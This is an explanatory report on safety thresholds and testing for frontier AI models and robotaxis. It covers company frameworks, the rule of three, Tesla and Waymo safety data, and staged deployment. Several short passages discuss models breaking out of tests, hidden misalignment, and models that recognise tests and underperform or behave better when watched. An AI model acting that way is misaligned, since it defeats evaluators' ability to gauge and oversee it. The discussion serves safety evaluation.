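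The two possible mistakes would also have had very different consequences. If OpenAI had waited until 1 September and Astra had been stolen in August, or had broken out of a test, no later finding could have undone the damage. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work.

Those weeks still matter to a company in a close race, and safeguards can be expensive to run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defending computer networks. A company that made precautionary designations too readily would get less protection from them over time, because its staff would have good reason to look for ways around them.

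OpenAI took precautions with more than one model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for tightening safeguards throughout training. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after the incident. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

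### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* defined increasing levels of AI ability and, for each, a set of required safeguards called an AI Safety Level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

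The rewritten policy relies much more on written argument. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains goals for the company's safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. One section covers outside review of those reports, and the AI Safety Levels now appear in an appendix. Anthropic also separates its recommendations for the industry from its own commitments, some of which depend on what competitors do.

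Anthropic still uses capability thresholds, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated ones for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. But much of the report is an argument about how likely harm is. It makes eight main claims about the danger that models might pursue aims Anthropic did not intend, and most of them use words such as "unlikely" or "low".

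Anthropic's claim that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere depends heavily on judgement. The company supports it with four other claims. Its experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the current models' behaviour each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce it and a review of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.

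Each of these four findings is weaker than the conclusion. Together they can still support it, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If models recognised tests and behaved well in them, both the assessment of current models and the record of earlier ones might be misleading. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Readers could accept every experiment in the report and still disagree about whether "very unlikely" is justified.

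Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. The company runs tests designed to warn it before a model reaches a level. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before release and secures the model's weights according to the risk. For advanced AI research abilities, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

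| Company | What triggers action | What must follow | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches High or Critical, or OpenAI cannot rule that out | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Whether the evidence fits the wording, and whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough |
| Anthropic | A periodic assessment of its models, partly against capability thresholds | A Risk Report, with outside review in some cases, and work towards the goals in its roadmap | How likely each kind of harm is, and whether the whole argument holds |
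| Google DeepMind | An early-warning test raises an alert, or a model reaches a Critical Capability Level | A response plan, then a safety case and suitable security | Where to set the alert, and whether the safety case is good enough |

All three companies need judgement, but at different points. When OpenAI or Google DeepMind finds that a model has reached a level, a known type of response follows. Anthropic can consider evidence that fits no level, such as several small weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination, but outsiders have fewer fixed criteria for saying that Anthropic has broken its own rule.

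### The EU's code of practice

A company that operates in the European Union also has to satisfy a regulator. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, covers how developers should construct their thresholds but doesn't set the levels.

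For each serious risk, the developer defines a series of risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what the model can do, but they may also include its tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. These rules are its acceptance criteria, like those Waymo writes for its cars.

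The developer must also leave a safety margin that reflects uncertainty about where the risk comes from, how well the tests measure it and how well the safeguards work. If testers may have failed to bring out everything a model can do, the developer should act while the model's measured capabilities are still some way below the tier. This makes precaution part of the method, whereas OpenAI made its decision about Astra in response to one set of results.

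Under the code, developers also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has already reached, and give their reasons. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. A company that expects to cross a tier within six months has little excuse for waiting until then to start work on the safeguards.

OpenAI has responded to the code with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its public summary for the EU. The company uses its *Preparedness Framework* to set out its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

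### Why few thresholds are numbers

Most capability thresholds depend on vague words such as "many", "hardened" and "sufficiently". OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is an exception. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI can set that number because it knows how long its own earlier models took to develop.

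There is no such record for cyberattacks. To turn a test score into a probability of disaster, a developer would need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how good their targets' defences were and how often the safeguards would fail. It can measure the safeguards' failure rate in part, but mostly has to guess the rest. A threshold of, say, one catastrophic attack in 10,000 years would look precise but give testers nothing to check.

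A threshold defined by a test score is easy to check but goes out of date. If OpenAI had defined Critical as 90 per cent on ExploitBench, Astra would have reached that threshold, but so might a weaker model that had seen the answers in training. A threshold that describes an ability stays useful because the developer can replace an outdated test with a new one for the same ability, as OpenAI did with the 20 recent flaws.

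Defenders of qualitative thresholds can also point out that a fixed score gives companies a reason to aim just below it, and that experts can weigh evidence that benchmarks miss. For example, the attack Astra built against a hardened browser is probably more informative than any percentage score.

The weakness of a threshold defined in words is that the company interpreting it has a great deal of money at stake. The company can decide that two systems are not "many", or that a safeguard which fails one time in twelve is "sufficient", and nobody outside can show that it broke its rule. It can also change the definition. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds between one Risk Report and the next, and OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical level. These changes may not have weakened anything, and old definitions do need repair. But Waymo sets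 or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to fit the target to the result.

The Astra case partly supports both sides. OpenAI applied a vague threshold early and against its own commercial interest. Its decision on safeguards is harder to assess, because nobody outside the company knows what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for falling short on conduct, so its standard can stop a release. A developer could keep the qualitative description of an ability and still publish, before testing, which results would be too weak to allow release. That would answer much of the criticism without requiring developers to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, which nobody can do.

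### A common limit based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* of 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of threshold. He argues that developers should agree on common limits, based partly on a measure called perplexity, and commit to not crossing them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, developers train a model on a huge collection of text by having it predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They then test the model on text kept out of training. Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in the test, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A lower score means better predictions.

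OpenAI's score on its main test set, the company's own internal code, has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its recent models. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when the company moved to a model that scored about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability would be about 50 per cent, but does not know what they will be.

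Pachocki argues for a limit partly because he thinks that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, similar to the sudden results in mathematics, and that progress on monitoring probably could not keep up. Capability tests can only find abilities that somebody has thought to test for. Perplexity would give developers a reason to pause and investigate before they knew what the new ability was.

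The proposal would set a limit on development that developers could exceed after a concrete achievement. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He hopes further limits would follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). But Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes, so developers could not yet apply the proposal.

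The most serious problem is that perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the measure may be more useful now, but a company that reached the limit could still make its models more dangerous by other means.

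Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers use different test sets and divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft compared its model directly with OpenAI's by using OpenAI's test set and the same method of dividing text. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called this access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested measuring per byte of text instead of per token. That would remove the differences caused by tokens, but companies would still need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

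Even a perfectly comparable score would not show how dangerous a model was. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. The scale also has an unknown floor, because some text is impossible to predict. He expects small gains near that floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so with evenly spaced limits, each step could allow a bigger jump than the last.

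Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, doubted it was exactly the right measure but preferred it to limits on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

A perplexity limit is probably best used as a signal for every developer to stop and test more thoroughly, whatever the model turns out to be able to do. It could not replace thresholds such as High and Critical, because developers have to know which harm they are guarding against before they can choose the safeguards.

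## Testing whether the threshold has been met

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous self-driving car can go a long time without one. A developer whose cars have had no fatal crashes has to work out how much that record proves about their safety, then find other evidence for what it can't establish. Developers of frontier models have a similar problem when a model fails to do something dangerous in a test.

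### What a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a certain kind of event, such as an injury. Let *p* be the unknown chance of an event in any one mile. Assume that *p* is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles without an event is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, where e is about 2.718.

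At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a developer can rule out any event rate *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so the highest rate the developer cannot rule out is about 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, a fleet that has driven 300,000 miles without an injury could still have a true rate as high as one injury per 100,000 miles. The rate could also be far lower, but 300,000 miles is too few to tell.

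The rule is common in medicine, where drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. It first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains that researchers can also choose a different level of confidence. At 99 per cent, the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50 per cent it becomes 0.7.

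The formula works only if someone would have noticed any event that occurred. When a study finds no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the researchers followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. A company that counts only some kinds of crash can report none over any distance, even if its cars have had crashes of other kinds.

### RAND's mileage calculation

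*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

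Testing for less severe events takes far fewer miles, but the distance grows quickly if the developer wants to measure an event's rate precisely or show a modest improvement on human drivers.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
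| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row gives the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. If the car is only 5 per cent better, the developer needs 215 billion miles of driving to show fewer deaths.

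Even a car much safer than a human driver may not complete the 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing so. A car twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance, and one ten times as safe would still have at least one death about a quarter of the time. The test can continue after one death, but the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

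The human death rate is also uncertain. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Koopman and Widen use a more recent rate of one death per 74 million miles, which would reduce the required distance to 222 million miles. Minor crashes are harder to compare because people often don't report them. Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported rate of 190. A company that records every minor crash could therefore appear less safe than human drivers even if its cars crash less often.

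By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver, almost as far as RAND's calculation requires. At the 2013 rate of deaths per mile for human driving, only about three deaths would be expected over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo also took years of public service to drive that far, and a developer needs evidence before it first removes the driver.

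### Tesla's driverless mileage

In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents". He added that any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

If "notable" included every injury crash, Tesla's record would, by the rule of three, exclude only rates above about one per 127,000 miles. Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* (2026) compares the claim with a benchmark from a Waymo study, which found 2.78 injury crashes per million miles among human drivers in similar cities. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 35 per cent chance of none. Tesla's record could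 not rule out an injury crash rate almost three times the human rate.

Live in the Future also points out that Tesla had not published a definition of "notable". Without one, outsiders could not tell which events the rule of three applied to. In May, a Tesla robotaxi in Houston hit a tree stump after a remote operator took control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026). If nobody was on board to supervise, this crash does not fit Elluswamy's description of the incidents.

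On 3 September Tesla announced that the fleet had passed one million unsupervised miles. A million miles without an injury crash would rule out rates above about one per 333,000 miles, a limit still slightly worse than the human benchmark of one per 360,000. But Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) shows that the July claim covered only the first 380,000 miles, so the other 620,000 had to be checked separately.

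Tesla did not provide the data for that check at the time. James (2026) noted in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla had disclosed no detailed safety figures, and TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* adds that the company did not say whether the miles included testing. Federal records list two collisions from August in which remote operators drove robotaxis into a parked car and a dumpster, both at about 1 mile per hour or less and without injuries. If those cars had no monitor on board, Tesla's million miles could still have been free of injuries, but not of collisions.

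In October Tesla published a much more useful safety report, described in Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Its driverless cars covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October. Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, including when a remote operator was driving. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

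Some of these zeros are much stronger evidence than others. If Tesla's cars were only as safe as its human benchmark, they would have had about one chance in 9,000 of having no injury crashes, and one in 60 of having no airbag deployments. But they would have had a 59 per cent chance of hitting no pedestrians or cyclists, so that result is almost no evidence that they are safer for people outside the car.

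Tesla also defines injuries narrowly, counting one only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It therefore left out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Its estimate for human drivers works out at about 2.9 injury crashes per million miles, close to Waymo's benchmark, which covers crashes regardless of fault. Tesla may therefore be comparing a narrow count of its own crashes with a broad count of human ones. Even if half of the human crashes should be excluded, cars as safe as human drivers would have only about a 1 per cent chance of a clean record. The report is fairly good evidence that the cars caused fewer injuries than human drivers would have, provided that the benchmark suits the roads they used.

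The driving record is much weaker evidence about safety in particular conditions. Only 113,000 of the miles were driven in rain. The rule of three applies to each condition separately, so having no injuries over that distance rules out only injury rates above one per 38,000 miles in rain.

In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving. Nobody can use the new total in the formula until Tesla separates supervised from unsupervised miles.

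### Less severe events

A developer can learn more from the same mileage by studying events that happen more often than deaths or serious injuries. These leading indicators include minor crashes, near misses, hard braking and traffic violations.

Waymo's record in Atlanta shows how less severe crashes can provide evidence of safety when serious ones are rare. The company estimated that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries in 5.4 million miles there. Waymo had none, but a typical driver would also have had about a 30 per cent chance of having none. Waymo also had 86 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 94 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment than estimated for a typical driver, and both of these differences were statistically significant.

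An earlier edition of Waymo's safety data gave a rate of zero for crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars in Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo still left both cities out of its chart of differences from human drivers because its cars had not driven far enough there.

Leading indicators can mislead because a system may do well on common events and badly on rare ones. Waymo's improvement over its human benchmark varies a lot even among ordinary crashes. In one set of results, it had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 44 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. The first figure would have been a poor estimate of the second, and predicting deaths from minor crashes requires a larger extrapolation.

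Low-speed crashes are particularly poor evidence of how safely a car drives at high speed. In the 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports in the federal database, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile per hour and the highest was 29, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). The cars mostly stayed off highways, so these reports would be little help in detecting a car that brakes too late at 65 miles per hour.

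Violations can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), the federal road safety agency was examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis had exceeded the speed limit near schools. None of those incidents involved a crash or an injury, so a count of crashes or injuries would miss them. But the number of violations recorded depends on who is watching, and a developer still has to judge how much a given violation raises the risk of a death.

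### Simulation, test tracks and replayed takeovers

Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road mileage with other methods, such as simulation and tests of specific scenarios, but warn that some uncertainty would remain.

In simulation, a developer can test its driving software on thousands of versions of a dangerous situation without endangering anyone, for example by varying the speed of a cyclist who swerves into the car's path. But the simulated cyclist behaves as the developer's model of cyclists predicts, and the simulation may not reproduce the glare or dirt that confuses real sensors. If the simulator leaves out a hazard, running it for more miles won't show how the software handles that hazard. A developer can partly test the simulator by recreating events from the road and checking whether the results match, but it will have the fewest real examples of the worst crashes.

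Tests on a closed course, or test track, use the real car, so its brakes and sensors behave as they would on the road. Staff can pull a dummy child out from behind a parked van to see whether the car stops. But each run takes time to set up, and 30 successful runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 10 per cent. Engineers may also know the scenarios in advance and adjust the software to pass them. A car that stops reliably for one dummy on an empty track may do worse on a crowded street.

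Developers can also replay occasions when a safety driver took over, as Waymo does, and count those that would probably have ended in a crash. Crash records leave these out, so they can make the software look safer than it is. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, reported more than a dozen accidents and blamed humans for all of them, but its test drivers had also prevented its cars from causing an accident 13 times (Fortune, 2016).

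The weakness of replay is that the developer has to guess how other people would have reacted. If a car drifted towards another lane, a driver in that lane might have braked in time or not noticed. A small change in the assumed reaction can turn a near miss into a serious crash, and the developer has an interest in choosing the one that gives the milder outcome.

The raw number of takeovers is a much worse measure of safety than the number of prevented crashes. Drivers take over for many reasons that have little to do with safety, such as a closed road or an impatient passenger. A cautious driver may also take over long before there is any danger. Suppose two companies test their cars over the same distance on similar roads. One has 1,000 takeovers, five of which prevented a crash, and the other has 50, 20 of which prevented a crash. The second company's car is more dangerous, even though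 it had far fewer takeovers.

Drivers may intervene less often because the software has improved, but also because the company has moved its tests to easier streets or told them to wait longer before acting, or because they have come to trust the car too much. A count of crashes with a supervisor on board can also mislead, since it leaves out the crashes that the supervisor prevented. Electrek pointed out in 2025 that Tesla had published no data on how often its monitors prevented crashes.

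These methods are most convincing when their results agree, because the methods tend to fail for different reasons. Good results from both a simulator and a replay are less reassuring if the company used the same model of other drivers for both.

### Software updates and repeated attempts

All of these calculations assume that the system carrying passengers will be the same as the one tested and used in the same way, but self-driving companies regularly change both the system and how it is used. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that RAND's inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

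For example, a company might release 12 versions of its driving software in a year and drive a million miles on each without an injury. If the versions are essentially the same, the company has 12 million miles without an injury and can rule out rates above one injury per 4 million miles. If each version drives very differently, only the latest version's million miles are relevant to it, and the company can rule out only rates above one injury per 333,000 miles. Real cases usually fall between these two. Correcting a street name on a map hardly weakens the old evidence, whereas a new neural network that controls the whole car could have faults that no earlier version had.

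Tesla's next major release could be a change of the second kind. Tesla says version 15 of its software has roughly ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as earlier versions. In September, when the robotaxis ran only from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., Elluswamy also linked it to 24-hour service. The release could therefore change both the software and the hours it operates. The 3.1 million miles in the October report would still be relevant, but they should count for much less than the same distance driven by the new software at all hours.

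Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by testing the new version in every situation that caused trouble for the old one. These tests are good at finding faults that have come back but poor at finding new ones.

Repeated attempts at the same test also make it more likely that an unsafe version will pass by chance. Suppose that a test wrongly passes an unsafe version 5 per cent of the time, and that the results are independent. If a developer tests ten unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 20 versions, it is about 64 per cent.

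Even an honest developer can get a false pass. Developers should fix a car that fails and test it again, but the version that eventually passes may do so by chance rather than because it is safe. Successive versions share much of their code, so their results are not fully independent and the chance of a false pass may be lower than 40 per cent. However, engineers who keep adjusting the software to pass the same scenarios may improve its score without making it safer in others.

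The developer would have to limit the chance of a false pass to about 0.5 per cent per attempt to keep the overall chance at 5 per cent across ten independent attempts. If the test requires a set number of miles without a failure, each version would have to drive about three-quarters more miles. Keeping some scenarios secret from the engineers is cheaper than driving the extra miles, and it also stops them from tuning the software to the test. Outsiders need to know how many earlier versions failed, because a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

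A company can make the same mistake with mileage if it starts counting again after every crash. A fleet with one injury per 333,000 miles has only a 5 per cent chance of driving any particular million miles without one, but if it drives for long enough it will complete a million miles in a row without one. Live in the Future suggests that one incident "resets the clock". The better method is to keep all the miles and count the incident. Tesla would need about 1.08 million miles with no injury crashes to show that its rate was below the human benchmark of 2.78 per million, or about 1.7 million miles in total if it had one.

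### Testing what a frontier model can do

The rule of three also applies to a model that keeps failing a dangerous task. If a model fails all 100 of its test attempts to break into a network, its true success rate could still be about 3 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who made 1,000 similar attempts might succeed about 30 times.

A larger problem is that a criminal's attempts may differ from the testers' attempts. Bringing out a system's abilities is known as elicitation, and testing reveals only the abilities that testers manage to bring out. A criminal with clearer instructions, better software tools or more time might succeed where the testers failed.

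Testers can bring out more of a model's ability by giving it good tools, plenty of computing power and many attempts, and by having experts guide it past its mistakes. They can also remove its refusals, since a model may refuse a task it is able to do. Some developers train the model further on the dangerous task to see how quickly it improves. These methods can't establish the most a model can do, because somebody may find a better method after release. A developer can therefore be confident that a model is below a capability threshold only if its best test results fall well short of it, which is the purpose of the safety margin in the EU's code of practice.

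A test can also be too easy. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, for example, did not reveal how much more the model could do.

In 2026, METR's tests reached the limit of what they could reliably measure. METR gives models tasks of different lengths, judged by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In January 2026 it put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. A few months later, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

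To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which the model fails. When a model can do nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks and on the statistical method. A result of "at least 16 hours" would show that a model had crossed a threshold of eight hours, but not that it was below a threshold of 40 hours. Harder tests take time to build, partly because somebody has to establish how long a person needs for each task, so models that improve quickly can do nearly all the tasks in a new set soon after it is finished.

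Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company, an unusually tidy set of files or a temptation that seems too convenient. A model that notices them might underperform on a dangerous task and seem less capable than it is, or follow its instructions more carefully than it would in ordinary use. In either case the developer could release it with inadequate safeguards.

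Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but if the model recognises the test every time, the developer only gets a more precise measurement of how it behaves in tests. More realistic tests help, and so does comparing the results with the model's behaviour in real work. However, the developer most needs that comparison before release, when there is little real work to compare with.

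## Dividing deployment into stages

Testing before release cannot make a developer certain that a system meets its safety threshold, so developers usually release the system to only a few people at first. Each stage of deployment should limit the harm if the developer set the threshold wrongly or missed a fault in testing. It should also produce evidence for deciding whether to move to the next stage, because without new evidence the stage only delays the risk.

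### What a stage plan contains

A stage plan has six parts, shown here for an invented robotaxi service.

| Part | What the developer decides | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Where, when and for whom the system may operate | Adult volunteers on city streets, in daylight and dry weather |
| Number of units | How many cars, or how many users of a model, are active at once | 20 cars |
| Duration | How long the stage lasts, in time or in use | 90 days at 100 miles per car per day |
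| Entry condition | What must be true before the stage begins | The current software has met every target in simulation and with safety drivers |
| Exit condition | Which results open the next gate | No serious events, and a rate of minor crashes below a set limit |
| Stop condition | Which results suspend the stage early | One serious event that the software may have caused |

A stage can miss its exit condition without triggering its stop condition. If the 90 days included hardly any rush-hour traffic, for example, the developer would have no reason to take the cars off the road but little basis for expanding the service, so it could extend the stage. If a plan sets a duration but no exit condition, the service expands by default when the time is up.

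The developer should write the stop condition before the stage begins. After a crash, managers have to decide quickly with incomplete information and may be tempted to treat the crash as a one-off.

### Limiting harm and gathering evidence

Suppose the invented robotaxi has one serious event per 400,000 miles, although its developer does not know this. The 20 cars cover 180,000 miles in 90 days, so the expected number of serious events is 0.45, and there is a 64 per cent chance of seeing none. The stage limits the harm well, but if no serious events occur, the developer can use the rule of three to rule out only rates above about one event per 60,000 miles, which is nearly seven times the true rate.

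The developer would need 1.2 million miles without an event to rule out rates above one per 400,000 miles. The 20 cars would take 600 days to drive that far. A fleet of 200 could do it in 60 days, but at the true rate it would have about three serious events over that distance. The developer therefore can't learn much about rare events from a small stage.

A larger fleet is also likely to have more serious events before the company can suspend it. Suppose the tests had missed a fault and the true rate was one serious event per 20,000 miles. The 20-car fleet would have its first event after ten days on average. If the company then took a week to investigate and suspend the service, it should expect 0.7 more events. With 200 cars, the first event would come after about a day, followed by about seven more in the week before the suspension. The larger fleet would reveal the fault sooner, but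 would have about eight serious events before the suspension, compared with fewer than two for the smaller fleet.

The example's exit condition is also not very good. A car with one serious event per 400,000 miles would fail it 36 per cent of the time, and a car four times as dangerous would pass it 17 per cent of the time. Serious events work better as a stop condition. In a small stage, the exit condition can rely more on events that are frequent enough to count, such as minor crashes and traffic violations, despite their weaknesses as predictors of deaths. The developer can also combine miles from successive stages if the software and conditions stay similar.

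Some ways of making a stage safer, such as keeping to low-speed streets, reduce the value of its evidence. Intensive preparation for one place can have the same effect. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi takes a big step toward Elon Musk's ultimate vision* relays a Reuters investigation based on interviews with former Tesla employees who labelled video for training the software. Before the Austin launch, their office doubled to about 300 people, who worked mainly on making that launch go smoothly. Staff mapped routes and trained the software on particular local hazards, which Tesla could not do on the scale Musk had in mind. If these accounts are right, a good record in Austin would be weaker evidence about safety in a city where Tesla had prepared less.

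### Waymo's and Tesla's stages

After it removes the operator from its cars, Waymo typically carries its own employees, then invited riders and then the general public. Freeways and further cities follow. In Phoenix it ran an invitation-only programme before it opened driverless rides to everyone in October 2020. It began driverless freeway trips there with employees in early 2024 and did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. (It suspended them a year later, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, as Asianet Newsable reported.)

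This order tends to change one thing at a time. If employees have ridden safely on city streets for months and problems appear when the cars enter freeways, the company knows roughly where to look. Employees are also easier to interview after a bad ride, and they have agreed to more risk than members of the public have. But other people on the road haven't agreed to any risk, and an employee-only stage protects them only by keeping the fleet small.

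According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), detailed maps speed up the company's checks in a new city, so that riders get a driverless car from their first trip. Waymo also uses simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the car.

Tesla began carrying customers much earlier in the process, in June 2025, about seven months before it started removing its employees from those rides. In the first week of June 2026, it announced unsupervised rides throughout its Austin service area. At the time, a website that tracks the fleet was following 25 vehicles, three of which still had monitors.

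Tesla then expanded quickly, and by early September it was also operating in Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa and had removed the monitors from most of its service outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The fleet drove about 620,000 of its first million unsupervised miles in roughly six weeks, Teslarati reported. On 3 September Tesla began offering public rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater designed to carry passengers without a driver. It extended Cybercab rides to Dallas in November. In the same week it invited a limited group of customers near Austin to reserve a Cybercab of their own, and barred them from modifying or reselling it.

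Tesla did limit the launch in some ways. It started with a small number of Cybercabs and told the federal road safety agency that it would add vehicles and locations gradually. It also ended service at 10 p.m. each night, although the cars had run until 2 a.m. for much of the previous year. Shorter hours can offset part of the risk of removing the monitors.

Tesla changed the cities, the supervision and the vehicle within a few months, so a rise in crashes would have been hard to trace to one cause. It did not break down its first million miles by city, so outsiders could not tell how many of them were on streets where the cars had already driven. The Cybercab also makes it harder to go back a stage because it has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. Tesla could not simply put a safety driver in the car if the software began to perform badly.

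Neither company has published complete exit conditions. Waymo has published its twelve criteria for judging a release, so outsiders can at least ask how a release did on each one, but it has not published the numerical targets or how many rides employees must take before the public can ride. Tesla does not appear to have published a measurable condition for any of its robotaxi steps. The closest it has come is saying that it was delaying mass expansion until it had added more of version 15 of its software, because it wanted higher confidence before putting thousands of empty cars on the road. That is a sensible reason to wait, but nobody outside Tesla can check when the company has become confident enough.

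### California's permit stages

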